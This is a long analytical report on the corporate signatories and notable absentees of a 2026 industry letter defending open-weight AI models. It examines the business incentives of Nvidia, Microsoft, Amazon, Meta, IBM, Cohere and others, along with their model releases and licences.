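Some of these reports also made mistakes in explaining why names were missing. 吕 wrote that OpenAI's "refusal" to sign exposed its defence of its commercial position, although its leaders spoke publicly of making AI available to everyone. The only evidence of a refusal was the missing signature, and OpenAI signed about a day later. 杨 was more careful, noting that OpenAI's stated views did not fundamentally oppose the letter, but still suggested that it had decided not to sign because of its commercial strategy. Neither writer considered that OpenAI might still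 have been deciding.

Writers made similar guesses about Google and Amazon. TechRadar found Google's absence hard to explain because the company regularly releases open models, and wondered whether the accusations against Moonshot had something to do with it. Google signed later the same day. IT Home cited a Forbes explanation that Amazon had a commercial interest in not signing, as the largest investor in Anthropic. That was a reasonable guess, but Amazon later signed, although Anthropic did not.

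Early on, reporters singled out four large companies that had not signed: OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. Three of them had signed by 2 August, so a company's absence from the list on launch day did not reliably mean it had decided against signing.

The coverage itself may have prompted some of the three companies to sign, since signing was an easy way to end stories in several outlets that they had broken with the rest of the industry. Google may also have been planning to sign already. Its executives had reportedly joined the private discussions behind the wider campaign, so its signature might have come late only because its lawyers were slow to approve it. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right for any of the three.

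### Foreign names under an American title

At least two of the first 25 signatories were not American. Mistral is French, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models, is German. But the letter is about American leadership, and the Chinese reports by IT Home, 杨 and 吕 all described the first 25 as American.

The live list is more international still. It includes these companies with their headquarters or main base abroad:

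- Cohere, in Canada
- SAP and Siemens, in Germany
- Nokia, in Finland, and Spotify, in Sweden
- Nebius, a cloud company in the Netherlands
- AI21, a model developer in Israel
- Sakana AI, a model developer in Japan
- Megaport, a networking company in Australia
- Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that also has a head office in North Carolina

The word "American" therefore describes the letter's audience better than its signatories. Decisions made in Washington also affect companies outside the United States. A restriction on American open-weight models would hurt a German software company that builds products on them, even if the company did not care which country led the field.

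Foreign model developers such as Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI have a less obvious stake. They might benefit if restrictions pushed innovation abroad, as the signatories warn, and a rule that stopped only American companies from publishing weights would remove some of their competitors. But a broadly worded rule against foreign models, even if written with China in mind, could shut them out of the American market. Given what Washington was discussing in July, exclusion was the more immediate possibility.

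Lenovo is the most surprising signatory, since the letter came out during an argument about Chinese AI, but it sells computers and servers and gains from open models much as Dell does. None of the leading Chinese model developers signed, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models available. Their signatures would have been awkward for the organisers. Fortune had already pointed out on launch day that President Xi Jinping was making a similar case for openness, which it called "a genuine problem" for the American coalition's message. It is unknown whether any Chinese developer asked to sign.

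### Who else is missing

Most reports mention that Anthropic did not sign. The final list also lacks Apple, Oracle, Salesforce, Adobe, the chip designer Qualcomm, two well-funded AI start-ups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, and the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle. Six of the 16 companies that made the White House safety commitments discussed earlier did not sign: Anthropic, Apple, Adobe, Salesforce, Inflection and Stability AI.

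Several of these organizations cannot reasonably be called opponents of open weights. The Allen Institute publishes the weights of its Olmo models along with the training data and code, which is more than the letter's definition of an open-weight model requires. Stability AI became famous by releasing the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

Thinking Machines is the clearest example. Someone relying only on the letter would have misjudged the company's position, but within days it publicly sided with the other signatories. Axios names it as a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July. The alliance calls for open research and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

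A name can be missing for many reasons. The organisers may never have approached the company, or its lawyers may have needed longer than ten days. It may have agreed with most of the letter but disliked one passage, such as the one on distillation, or it may avoid joint statements in general. No university signed, although the letter lists universities among the organisations that would benefit from open weights. This is probably because the organisers were mainly looking for companies, not because universities oppose open weights.

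A company's absence from the list is evidence that it opposes the letter only to the extent that opponents are more likely than supporters to be absent. Suppose that 5 per cent of the technology companies that supported the letter signed it, and no opponents did. Then 95 per cent of supporters were absent too, so a company's absence raises the odds that it is an opponent by a factor of only about 1.05. Now suppose that reporters kept naming a company as an absentee, and that three-quarters of supporters in that position would have signed to clear the matter up. Only a quarter of such supporters would still be absent, so the company's absence multiplies the odds by four. Both figures are invented for illustration, but they show why Anthropic's absence is stronger evidence of opposition than Oracle's, even before considering what Anthropic has written about open weights.

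Because the list closed in early August, it also doesn't show whether companies changed their minds after that. A company that came to agree with the letter in October could not have added its name, and one that turned against it that month may still be listed.

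## Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and companies that build on others' models

Axios noted in the letter's first week that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. Most of the 273 signatories sell chips, rent out computing power or build products on other companies' models, so they benefit from cheap models. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to predict because each also owns a large stake in a company that sells closed models.

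### How cheap models can sell chips

Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one increases sales of the other. For example, cheaper printers increase sales of ink. AI models and computing power are complements because every answer from a model takes time on a chip. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it. Competition between these companies pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Buyers then use the model for more tasks, which brings in more money for whoever supplies the computing power.

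In a hypothetical example, a buyer has $1 million to spend on tokens and can choose between a closed model and an open-weight one. Both need $3 of computing per million tokens.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Tokens the budget buys | 100 billion | 250 billion |
| Share that pays for computing | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Share left for the developer or host | $700,000 | $250,000 |

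The buyer spends the same amount either way, but computing suppliers receive two and a half times as much with the open-weight model. A chip company gets only part of the $3, which also covers electricity and buildings.

The result depends on the buyer using the whole budget. If the buyer needs only 100 billion tokens, the open-weight model costs $400,000 and the buyer keeps the other $600,000. Suppliers of computing still receive $300,000, so they neither gain nor lose. They do lose if the open-weight model is also much smaller. If it needs only $1 of computing per million tokens, usage must triple before they receive $300,000 again. The letter recommends such "efficient, specialized" models for everyday tasks.

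Nvidia can also lose sales while the whole market grows, because it competes with AMD and with the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. If the closed model ran entirely on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would need to supply 40 per cent of the open-weight model's computing to match its earlier sales.

The example also leaves out what the closed developer does with its $700,000. AI developers spend heavily on training their next models, which takes more chips. If this developer spends more than $450,000 on computing, which is quite possible, the closed model brings in more computing revenue than the open-weight one. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that roughly 70 per cent of the venture capital invested in AI goes on computing. If the developer spent its $700,000 in the same proportion, the closed model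 would bring in $790,000 for computing, against $750,000 for the open-weight one. Developers of open-weight models buy chips for training too, so the comparison could still go either way, and Nvidia can't assume that it gains whenever an open model replaces a closed one.

### Nvidia's bets on both kinds of model

Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to its results. On the August call, Kress told analysts that Nvidia's chips run "every model", and listed closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's alongside open ones, including the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek.

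Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet current demand, so more demand would not let it sell more of them now. Kress expected the shortage to last at least until the company's 2028 financial year ends in January 2028. Until then, extra demand from open models can help Nvidia raise prices, but it mainly helps the company secure customers for later.

OpenAI and Anthropic are large buyers of Nvidia's chips, but they are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers over time. The newsletter nextword claims in *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic* that Nvidia and Microsoft will lose out if Anthropic or OpenAI wins the market for business AI.

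Nvidia's own forecast fits Forlini's argument. Kress expected about half of the data-centre business to come from customers other than the largest cloud companies, such as governments, regional cloud providers and businesses with their own machines. Few of them want to design chips, and many want to run a model on their own premises, which usually requires the weights. For example, Nvidia is working with Noetra, Japan's national AI company, on a data centre that will produce open models. Nvidia has also started guaranteeing some regional cloud companies a minimum income in return for a share of their rental revenue above that level, so it earns money when it sells the chips and again when customers use them.

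Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, and lets companies use them commercially. In March 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Super, then its most capable open-weight model, with 128 billion parameters (weights). The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that month, citing a filing with the US financial regulator, that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. 吕 repeated the figure in July and described the plan as a way to make Nvidia's hardware the industry standard.

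The figure is less well supported than these reports suggest. Nvidia's quarterly filing for the period to 26 October 2025 lists a $26 billion commitment to rent computing power from cloud companies. The payments run from late in the 2026 financial year to 2031 and beyond, peaking at $6 billion a year. Nvidia expected to use the capacity for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its computing service. In its note on these commitments, Nvidia doesn't mention open-weight models, and it warns that the total will fall if the cloud companies cancel some of the capacity or sell it to others.

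The aggregator article *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* links the reported plan to this commitment, which had doubled from $12.6 billion three months earlier. The amount and period match, so the $26 billion figure probably came from this commitment, though the reporters may have used a later filing with different wording. Nvidia executives confirmed the plan to WIRED, according to The Decoder, so the company probably does intend to spend heavily on open models, but it didn't set aside $26 billion for them in the October filing. By July 2026 its cloud agreements had grown to $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*.

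Even if Nvidia spent all $26 billion on open models, that would be $5.2 billion a year, about as much as it took in every four days in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia also loses few sales by publishing the results, because it makes its money from hardware.

Nvidia has put more money into the labs that develop frontier models. Kress said in August that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in them, without giving a breakdown. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in the week of the letter it invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It also guarantees other companies' obligations. Fortune (2026) put its maximum exposure from these guarantees at $108.5 billion, most of it credit support for a site in Ohio where OpenAI will use Nvidia's chips.

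Critics call such deals circular financing, because Nvidia's support helps the labs buy Nvidia's chips. Kress rejected the criticism and said Nvidia could redeploy the chips to other customers if a lab ran into trouble. But Kress expected labs that rely on Nvidia's financial support to bring in roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year. If free models cut OpenAI's income so much that it could not pay for the Ohio site, Nvidia might have to cover part of the cost. Nvidia gains from a large supply of open models, but only as long as they don't ruin the closed labs.

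Huang, the letter's most prominent supporter, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November with immediate effect, and Kress became interim chief executive (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026). Five days later, Kress told analysts that it was "business as usual" (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). Kress was talking about the company as a whole, so the remark doesn't establish its policy on open weights. But Nvidia's reasons for supporting open weights don't depend on Huang, and Kress herself told investors in August that the company was gaining from both open and closed models.

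### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July, three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that aims to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Nvidia's launch statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, uses the Hugging Face breach as its main example of why defenders need models they can run themselves. It doesn't mention that GLM-5.2, the model that helped Hugging Face, is Chinese.

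The members also contribute technology. Nvidia offered models, training data and NOOA, a research framework that makes an AI agent's actions easier to test and trace. Microsoft contributed MDASH, which uses several AI agents to find and confirm security flaws. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on a system that lets AI agents prove their identity before they reach company data. Most of these tools would also be useful with a closed model, so they show that the members care about security software but are weaker evidence that the members want developers to publish frontier models.

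The alliance's requests to policymakers are slightly more specific than the letter's. Nvidia opposes "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems", so its position covers the most capable models as well as small ones. It accepts that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. It proposes combining openness with "rigorous evaluation", fast repairs and clear rules against malicious use. Nvidia does not say who should evaluate models, or whether a bad result should stop a developer from publishing a model.

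Axios counted more than 25 founding members besides SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines at the launch. By 25 October the statement listed more than 120 "inaugural partners", so, as with the letter, the current list doesn't show who was there on the first day. Amazon and Microsoft are on it. Adobe and Salesforce are too, although neither signed the letter. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are not.

Nvidia's statement, published three days after the letter, has a similar ending. Both closing passages begin with "The age of AI", continue with "With the right choices" and then use the phrase "That future is worth building". Nvidia either helped to write the letter or borrowed its ending. The similarity adds a little support to the view that Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort together.

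### If weights should be open, why not CUDA?

After the letter came out, the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser posted questions about when Nvidia would open CUDA and its graphics drivers, and what Microsoft's support for open weights meant for Windows and Office. CUDA is Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and programs written for it don't run on other companies' chips without conversion. *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟钧渤, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that developers reacted strongly to the posts. Some listed the many projects that Nvidia and Microsoft had already opened, while others pointed to inconsistencies in Anthropic's own statements over time.

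The developers had many examples of published code to list. Nvidia published the source code for part of its Linux graphics driver in 2022, and Microsoft publishes the code for its .NET programming platform and most of the code for its popular editor, Visual Studio Code. But these examples don't fully answer Schrittwieser, because the core of CUDA, Windows and Office, the products that tie customers to the two companies, remained closed.

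钟 thinks the two sides were talking past each other, because "open" can refer to weights, communication standards, the software that runs a model or an application's code, and opening each has different effects. In the letter, the signatories address all their requests to policymakers and do not ask any company to open anything, so Nvidia can sign it and keep CUDA closed without contradicting itself.

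Schrittwieser's point is stronger against the letter's promise that customers will not be "locked into a single provider". A company that downloads a model can leave its AI supplier, but leaving Nvidia is much harder if the company's software relies on CUDA. Nvidia favours open models, which help to sell its chips, but keeps control of the software that protects those sales. Nextword likewise says both companies embrace open source only when it is convenient. This helps explain why Nvidia signed, but it is irrelevant to whether restricting open weights would be good policy.

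### Microsoft and Amazon, which own parts of closed labs

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and held about 27 per cent of it after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. Both companies sell access to their partner's closed models and to open-weight models through their clouds, Azure and Amazon Web Services. In August, Amazon agreed to offer Nemotron on its cloud as part of a deal to add two million Nvidia chips to its data centres.

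These stakes do not seem to have decided either company's policy. Microsoft helped lead the effort from the start, and its partner OpenAI joined about a day later. Amazon signed within about ten days, although its partner Anthropic never did.

吕 reads Microsoft's signature as a hedge, because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses at the high end and its support for open models keeps it from depending on one closed supplier. This can be profitable. Suppose the buyer in the invented example moves from a closed model to an open-weight one, and a cloud company that owns 27 per cent of the closed developer supplies the computing in both cases. The developer loses $700,000, which costs the cloud company at most $189,000 as an owner. As the host of the open-weight model, the cloud company receives the $250,000 left after computing costs, so it gains overall even if it makes no profit on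 the extra computing. It would lose money if its stake were large enough or its hosting margin thin enough.

Anthropic's investors don't seem to have decided its policy. Anthropic did not sign the letter, although its investors Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft all did. Microsoft had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

These cases show that a company can own part of a closed lab and still support open weights in public. They are weaker evidence of how much such stakes matter when the company has more to lose. Signing did not require Amazon to promote an open model over Claude or to oppose a rule that Anthropic wanted. Amazon's decision to sell Nemotron is slightly stronger evidence, because it gives customers another alternative to Claude. But a cloud company gains from offering many models, and Amazon can add one without dropping another.

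Neither company's best-known releases come close to the frontier. Microsoft publishes the Phi family of language models under the permissive MIT licence. Phi-4, from December 2024, has about 14 billion parameters, and its files total around 30 gigabytes, roughly a fiftieth the size of Kimi K3's. Phi takes little compute to run, but Microsoft never meant it to match the strongest closed models. Microsoft has also trained larger models under the MAI name, starting with MAI-1-preview in 2025, which it kept closed.

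Amazon launched its main language models, called Nova, in December 2024 and kept the weights private. It has published narrower models, such as Chronos, which forecasts quantities like sales or electricity demand. These models are useful, but they contain little that Amazon might have sold as a general AI assistant. Judging by what both companies publish, their support for open weights is mostly support for selling access to models that others have released.

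### Replit, the start-ups and their investors

Replit, which sells a platform where people describe an app and AI writes the code, was among the first 25 signatories. It was not making its own models when Forlini spoke to the company in July. Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, told Forlini that a ban on Chinese models would "create an awful precedent". Catasta also hoped these models would put pressure on prices, given how much companies were spending on AI. Replit had tested Kimi K3 and found it "pretty exceptional" at design.

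A company like Replit pays for the models it builds on, so it benefits from open-weight models even if it never switches to one. Once it can credibly threaten to switch, the supplier of its closed model has a reason to offer a better price. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools of their own, and a company that relies on a competitor's models can't be sure that the price or terms will stay favourable.

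At the July prices Fortune reported when K3 launched, a start-up generating 10 billion tokens of output a month would pay $500,000 a month for Anthropic's Fable, $150,000 for K3 or $8,700 for DeepSeek's V4. The models are not equally good, and the cheaper ones may need more attempts. But a start-up with a few million dollars in the bank might be able to afford to run its product on one of the Chinese models and not on Fable.

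This explains why the nearly 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association were more direct than the big companies, naming Chinese models in their letter to President Trump. Nvidia and Microsoft could defend open models without mentioning China and keep their good relations with officials who were accusing Moonshot of theft. The start-ups had to say which models they meant, because a policy that protected only American ones could still raise their costs. They also took a greater political risk by defending Chinese products in Washington, so their letter is better evidence of what they want.

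Airbnb uses a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, but isn't among the signatories listed on Microsoft's page. It may not have wanted attention. The proposal to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models would affect businesses like Airbnb and Replit more than Nvidia.

Investors in start-ups have similar interests. 吕 notes that most start-ups can't afford to train very large models themselves. If Washington restricted open weights, they would need more money to reach the same point, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator would find it harder to sell their stakes at a profit.

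Andreessen Horowitz has investments on both sides of the issue. It led funding rounds for Mistral in 2023 and Black Forest Labs in 2024, and both companies publish model weights. It has also invested in OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Cheap open models could reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI while lowering costs for many of the smaller companies in its portfolio. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without knowing the size of each stake. Its signature suggests that it expects to gain overall, or at least that it sees little danger to its stake in OpenAI.

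The launch list was also narrower than it looks, because Andreessen Horowitz had ties to several other signatories. Besides Mistral and Black Forest Labs, it had backed Replit and Arena, a company that ranks AI models. In 2025, it and Y Combinator helped to start the American Innovators Network, a lobby group that also signed early. Andreessen Horowitz, four companies it had funded and a lobby group it supported therefore account for six of the first 25 names. Those six decisions to sign were not independent, although each signatory may have had its own reasons.

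Andreessen Horowitz has also spent money on AI policy. In 2025 it and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict AI regulation. An investor in open models and a founder of a closed lab could therefore agree on light regulation, even if their commercial interests differed.

### How the three largest companies answer the four questions

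| | Nvidia | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it oppose a ban? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What weights does it release? | Nemotron, for commercial use | Mainly small models such as Phi | Narrow models such as Chronos |
| Does it support mandatory tests that cover open models? | Supports evaluation, without a requirement | Proposed licences in 2023 and has not renewed the idea in the letter | No clear public position |
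| How should the law treat distillation? | Protect ordinary use and target unlawful extraction | The same | The same |

The answers about a ban are clearest for American models, while for Chinese models the companies' business is better evidence than their statements. Microsoft and Amazon have offered DeepSeek's models on their clouds since early 2025, and Amazon added Alibaba's Qwen later that year. The White House debated a ban in July on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers, and such a ban could have directly affected both companies.

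Microsoft distinguishes between a Chinese company's online service and its downloaded weights. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, partly because the data went to China. At the time, Microsoft was selling access to a DeepSeek model that ran on Microsoft's own servers. The distinction is defensible, though a downloaded model may still give biased answers or contain a backdoor.

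All three companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 that included testing their models before release. Microsoft had gone further that May, proposing that American law require a licence for the most capable models, with safety tests before deployment. Such a licence could have ruled out publishing weights if the law had required developers to keep control of their models after release. The July letter neither repeats nor withdraws the proposal. Microsoft may have changed its mind, or it may still want licences for a few models above some level of ability and consider a rule for open weights premature. Nvidia's call for "rigorous evaluation" could mean either voluntary or mandatory tests.

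The letter doesn't settle the hard cases of distillation, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon each have a reason to prefer a narrow rule. Nvidia has used answers from open models, including DeepSeek's and Qwen, to produce training data for Nemotron. This is ordinary distillation where the licences allow it, but a badly written law could restrict it.

Microsoft and Amazon face a different risk, because any penalties for hosting distilled models could apply to them. In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud the same week. It was apparently willing to sell the model before the accusation was resolved, even though it partly owned OpenAI.

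## Meta, IBM, Cohere and Mistral, which have published their own models' weights

Meta, IBM, Cohere and Mistral have each paid to train language models and then let people download them, whereas Microsoft and Amazon mainly sell access to models that other companies trained. Offering a model for download can cost its developer sales, because some people who download it would otherwise have paid for it. How much the developer loses depends on what else it sells and what its licence allows.

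### Earning money from a free model

Red Hat, which IBM bought for $34 billion in 2019, built its business on Linux, a free operating system. Red Hat sells subscriptions to tested updates, security fixes and help when something breaks. A model developer can sell similar support for its weights, as well as consulting, such as retraining a model on a customer's documents or connecting it to the customer's databases.

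Private installation suits banks, defence ministries and other customers that can't send their data to an outside company. The developer sets up the model on the customer's machines, usually with software that searches internal documents and controls which employees can see them. Published weights help sell this service, because the customer's engineers can test the model before signing a contract. But a developer can also give unpublished weights to a single customer. HSBC, for example, agreed in December 2025 to run Mistral's commercial models on its own systems.

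A developer can also publish weights for research and charge businesses to use them. This is hard to enforce because the developer can't see who is running a downloaded file. Large companies have lawyers and auditors who check licences, so they are more likely to pay than small ones.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers who each pay $100,000 a year. It publishes its model under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially, and 30 per cent of the customers switch to the free copy, so it loses $30 million. Another 20,000 businesses try the model and 2 per cent of them buy support for $50,000, which brings in $20 million. The developer is $10 million worse off. If the licence had banned free commercial use, perhaps only 5 per cent of customers would have left, and the developer would have lost $5 million. Even if half as many businesses had tried the model, support would have brought in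 $10 million, leaving the developer $5 million better off. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company that earns most of its money from its models might publish them for research only.

A company can also publish a model to push down its rivals' prices, since few customers will pay much for a closed model if a free one is nearly as good. 吕 explains Meta's Llama models this way. The strategy makes most sense for a company with another source of income, because the publisher earns nothing directly from the model. Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising, and it would rather not depend on a competitor for the AI in Facebook and WhatsApp.

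### What the licences allow

All the models in this table have downloadable weights, but a business can't use them all on the same terms.

| Licence | Examples | What a business may do |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Meta's Muse Glimmer, IBM's Granite 4.0, Mistral Large 3 | Use, change and resell the model free of charge if it keeps the legal notices |
| Custom licence with a size limit | Meta's Llama 3.2, Mistral's Devstral 2 | Use the model free of charge unless the business is above a set size |
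| Muse Model License | Meta's Muse Spark Open | Use the model within "limited commercial terms", which are free for many developers |
| Research or non-commercial licence | Cohere's Command A, Mistral Large 2 | Test the model, but sign a separate contract before using it commercially |

The licences' limits on company size differ greatly. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company to ask for permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. That affects only a few of Meta's largest competitors. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a programming model from December 2025, excludes companies with revenue above $20 million a month, which rules out many potential customers.

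The licence can also affect a developer's legal duties. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, links Meta's October release to this exemption. But the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or limit the number of users. Muse Spark Open's commercial terms may therefore disqualify it, while Muse Glimmer's Apache licence fits the exemption much better. Kitson also notes that a model that poses a systemic risk must meet the full requirements whatever its licence.

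### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, and copies spread online within about a week. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 and let all but the largest companies use it commercially for free. In an essay a year later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models and wrote that selling access to AI "isn't our business model".

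By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he wanted Meta to be careful about what it published because of the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Meta also had a commercial reason for caution. Its new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, started to prioritise models that the company could keep closed and charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

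The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said then the Muse family would include new open-source models. So more than three months before the letter, Meta had a general plan to publish weights.

Meta also began selling developers access to Muse Spark. It priced version 1.1 below rival models, whose prices Zuckerberg said included "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, as Google can. Meta could now put pressure on its rivals' prices without giving away weights. It also had a new reason to keep them private, since a free copy of Muse Spark would compete with its paid service.

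### Zuckerberg's article and the criticism of it

Meta had not published the weights of any Muse model when it signed the letter in July. According to 吕, Zuckerberg said he was proud to support open source, which he called an important force for giving people power and keeping it from being concentrated.

Zuckerberg developed the argument in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July. He starts from the question of who will have access to superintelligence. He rejects the idea that AI systems or a small group of experts should decide what is best for society, because people disagree about what makes a good life. He wants individuals to have powerful AI tools and to choose how to use them. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes his description of "balance of power as the foundation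 of safety".

Zuckerberg argues that broad access helps cybersecurity, as it has with open-source software. For biological risks, he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on how companies deploy advanced models. The two positions are hard to combine in one open-weight model. A developer that publishes a model for cybersecurity defenders can't control what other people ask it about biological viruses. The developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release, and users might be able to restore some of it by retraining the model.

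The article mainly calls for broad access, which doesn't require open weights. A company can give billions of people access to a closed model through an app, and Meta plans to do this with its Muse assistant. A reader could agree with most of the article and still think Meta should keep its weights private.

Mark Sullivan criticized Meta more strongly that week in Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models*. He found it ironic that Meta was arguing for openness after largely giving up on open models, and called the article "a perfect illustration of how cheap advocacy and good intentions can be". He thought Muse Spark was unlikely to become open-weight soon, because frontier models cost so much to develop and investors want a return.

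### What Meta has released since July

Meta answered on 10 August by publishing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its own Muse Spark. Hugging Face (2026) recommended it for people who want to run a model locally to protect their privacy or reduce costs. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the model's Apache licence as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

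Meta also promised to publish the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release the weights "in coming weeks". Meta's promise can be checked because it names a model and a rough date, while the letter contains no checkable promise of this kind.

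Meta kept the promise a little over nine weeks later, announcing the release on 15 October in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they fit on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A small business could run the model in its office, although the computers would be expensive.

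By then, Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two stronger ones, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and compared Muse Wonder Full with a newer Muse Spark 1.3. Meta did not publish the weights of any of the three. It sells Muse Wonder through its developer service and offers Muse Wonder Full to subscribers of its programming tool. Meta also planned to use Muse Wonder in Muse, its personal AI agent, starting with subscribers. According to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agent's successful launch in September could help Meta turn its heavy spending on AI into subscription revenue.

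Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, said that Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson. This doesn't explain why Meta also kept its next model, Muse Ember, closed. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presented Ember on 9 November as a cheap model for repetitive work. *Muse Ember* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis lists it as proprietary. Ember scores within a point of Muse Spark 1.3 on Artificial Analysis's index and costs less than an eighth as much for output. Such a model could sell well, so Meta more likely kept it closed for commercial reasons.

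Sullivan's forecast about Muse Spark proved wrong within three months. Muse Spark Open is a large, recent model that Meta had been selling, and Meta gave up more by publishing it than by signing the letter. But Sullivan was right that Meta argues for openness while keeping its best models closed. Meta lets anyone use the small Glimmer commercially, limits commercial use of the much larger Spark Open, and doesn't publish Wonder at all.

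### IBM's Granite models

IBM earned about three-quarters of its revenue from software and consulting in 2024. Its Granite models are fairly small and meant for business tasks such as searching documents, summarising text and writing code. IBM has released its main Granite language models under Apache 2.0 since 2024. The largest version of Granite 4.0, from October 2025, has 32 billion parameters, about as many as Muse Glimmer.

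A company can download Granite and use it in a product without paying IBM. If it runs the model on IBM's paid platform, watsonx, it also gets tools for managing the model and IBM's promise to cover certain copyright claims over the model's output. Large companies often care more about this protection than about the model's price. IBM can also charge them for consultants to install Granite and adapt it to their data.

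In January 2025 IBM said it had won more than $5 billion of generative AI business since mid-2023, about four-fifths of it in consulting. This figure includes work with other companies' models, so it doesn't show how much IBM earns from Granite. In October 2025 IBM also agreed to build Anthropic's Claude into some of its software. IBM can still sell software and consulting to customers who prefer Claude to Granite.

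IBM supported open models long before the letter. In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development. IBM's signature fits its releases and earlier statements. But IBM has never had to decide whether to give away a frontier model that customers would pay a lot for, so its record can't show what it would do in that case.

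### Why Cohere joined

Cohere had signed by 27 July, when *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported 77 signatories. The Canadian company sells AI to businesses and governments. Reuters reported in May 2025 that private installations made up about 85 per cent of its business.

Cohere publishes the weights of its main models but restricts commercial use. Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and can run on two AI chips. Its licence allows people to download, study and modify it for non-commercial purposes only. A business needs a contract with Cohere before it can use the model for its customers. Cohere has released some smaller products under less restrictive licences. In March 2026 it released Transcribe, a speech-recognition model, under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

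The letter's argument about customer control closely resembles Cohere's sales pitch, which appeals particularly to governments and banks outside the United States that don't want to rely on an American cloud service. Cohere also sells to American customers, so it has reason to oppose a broad rule against foreign models.

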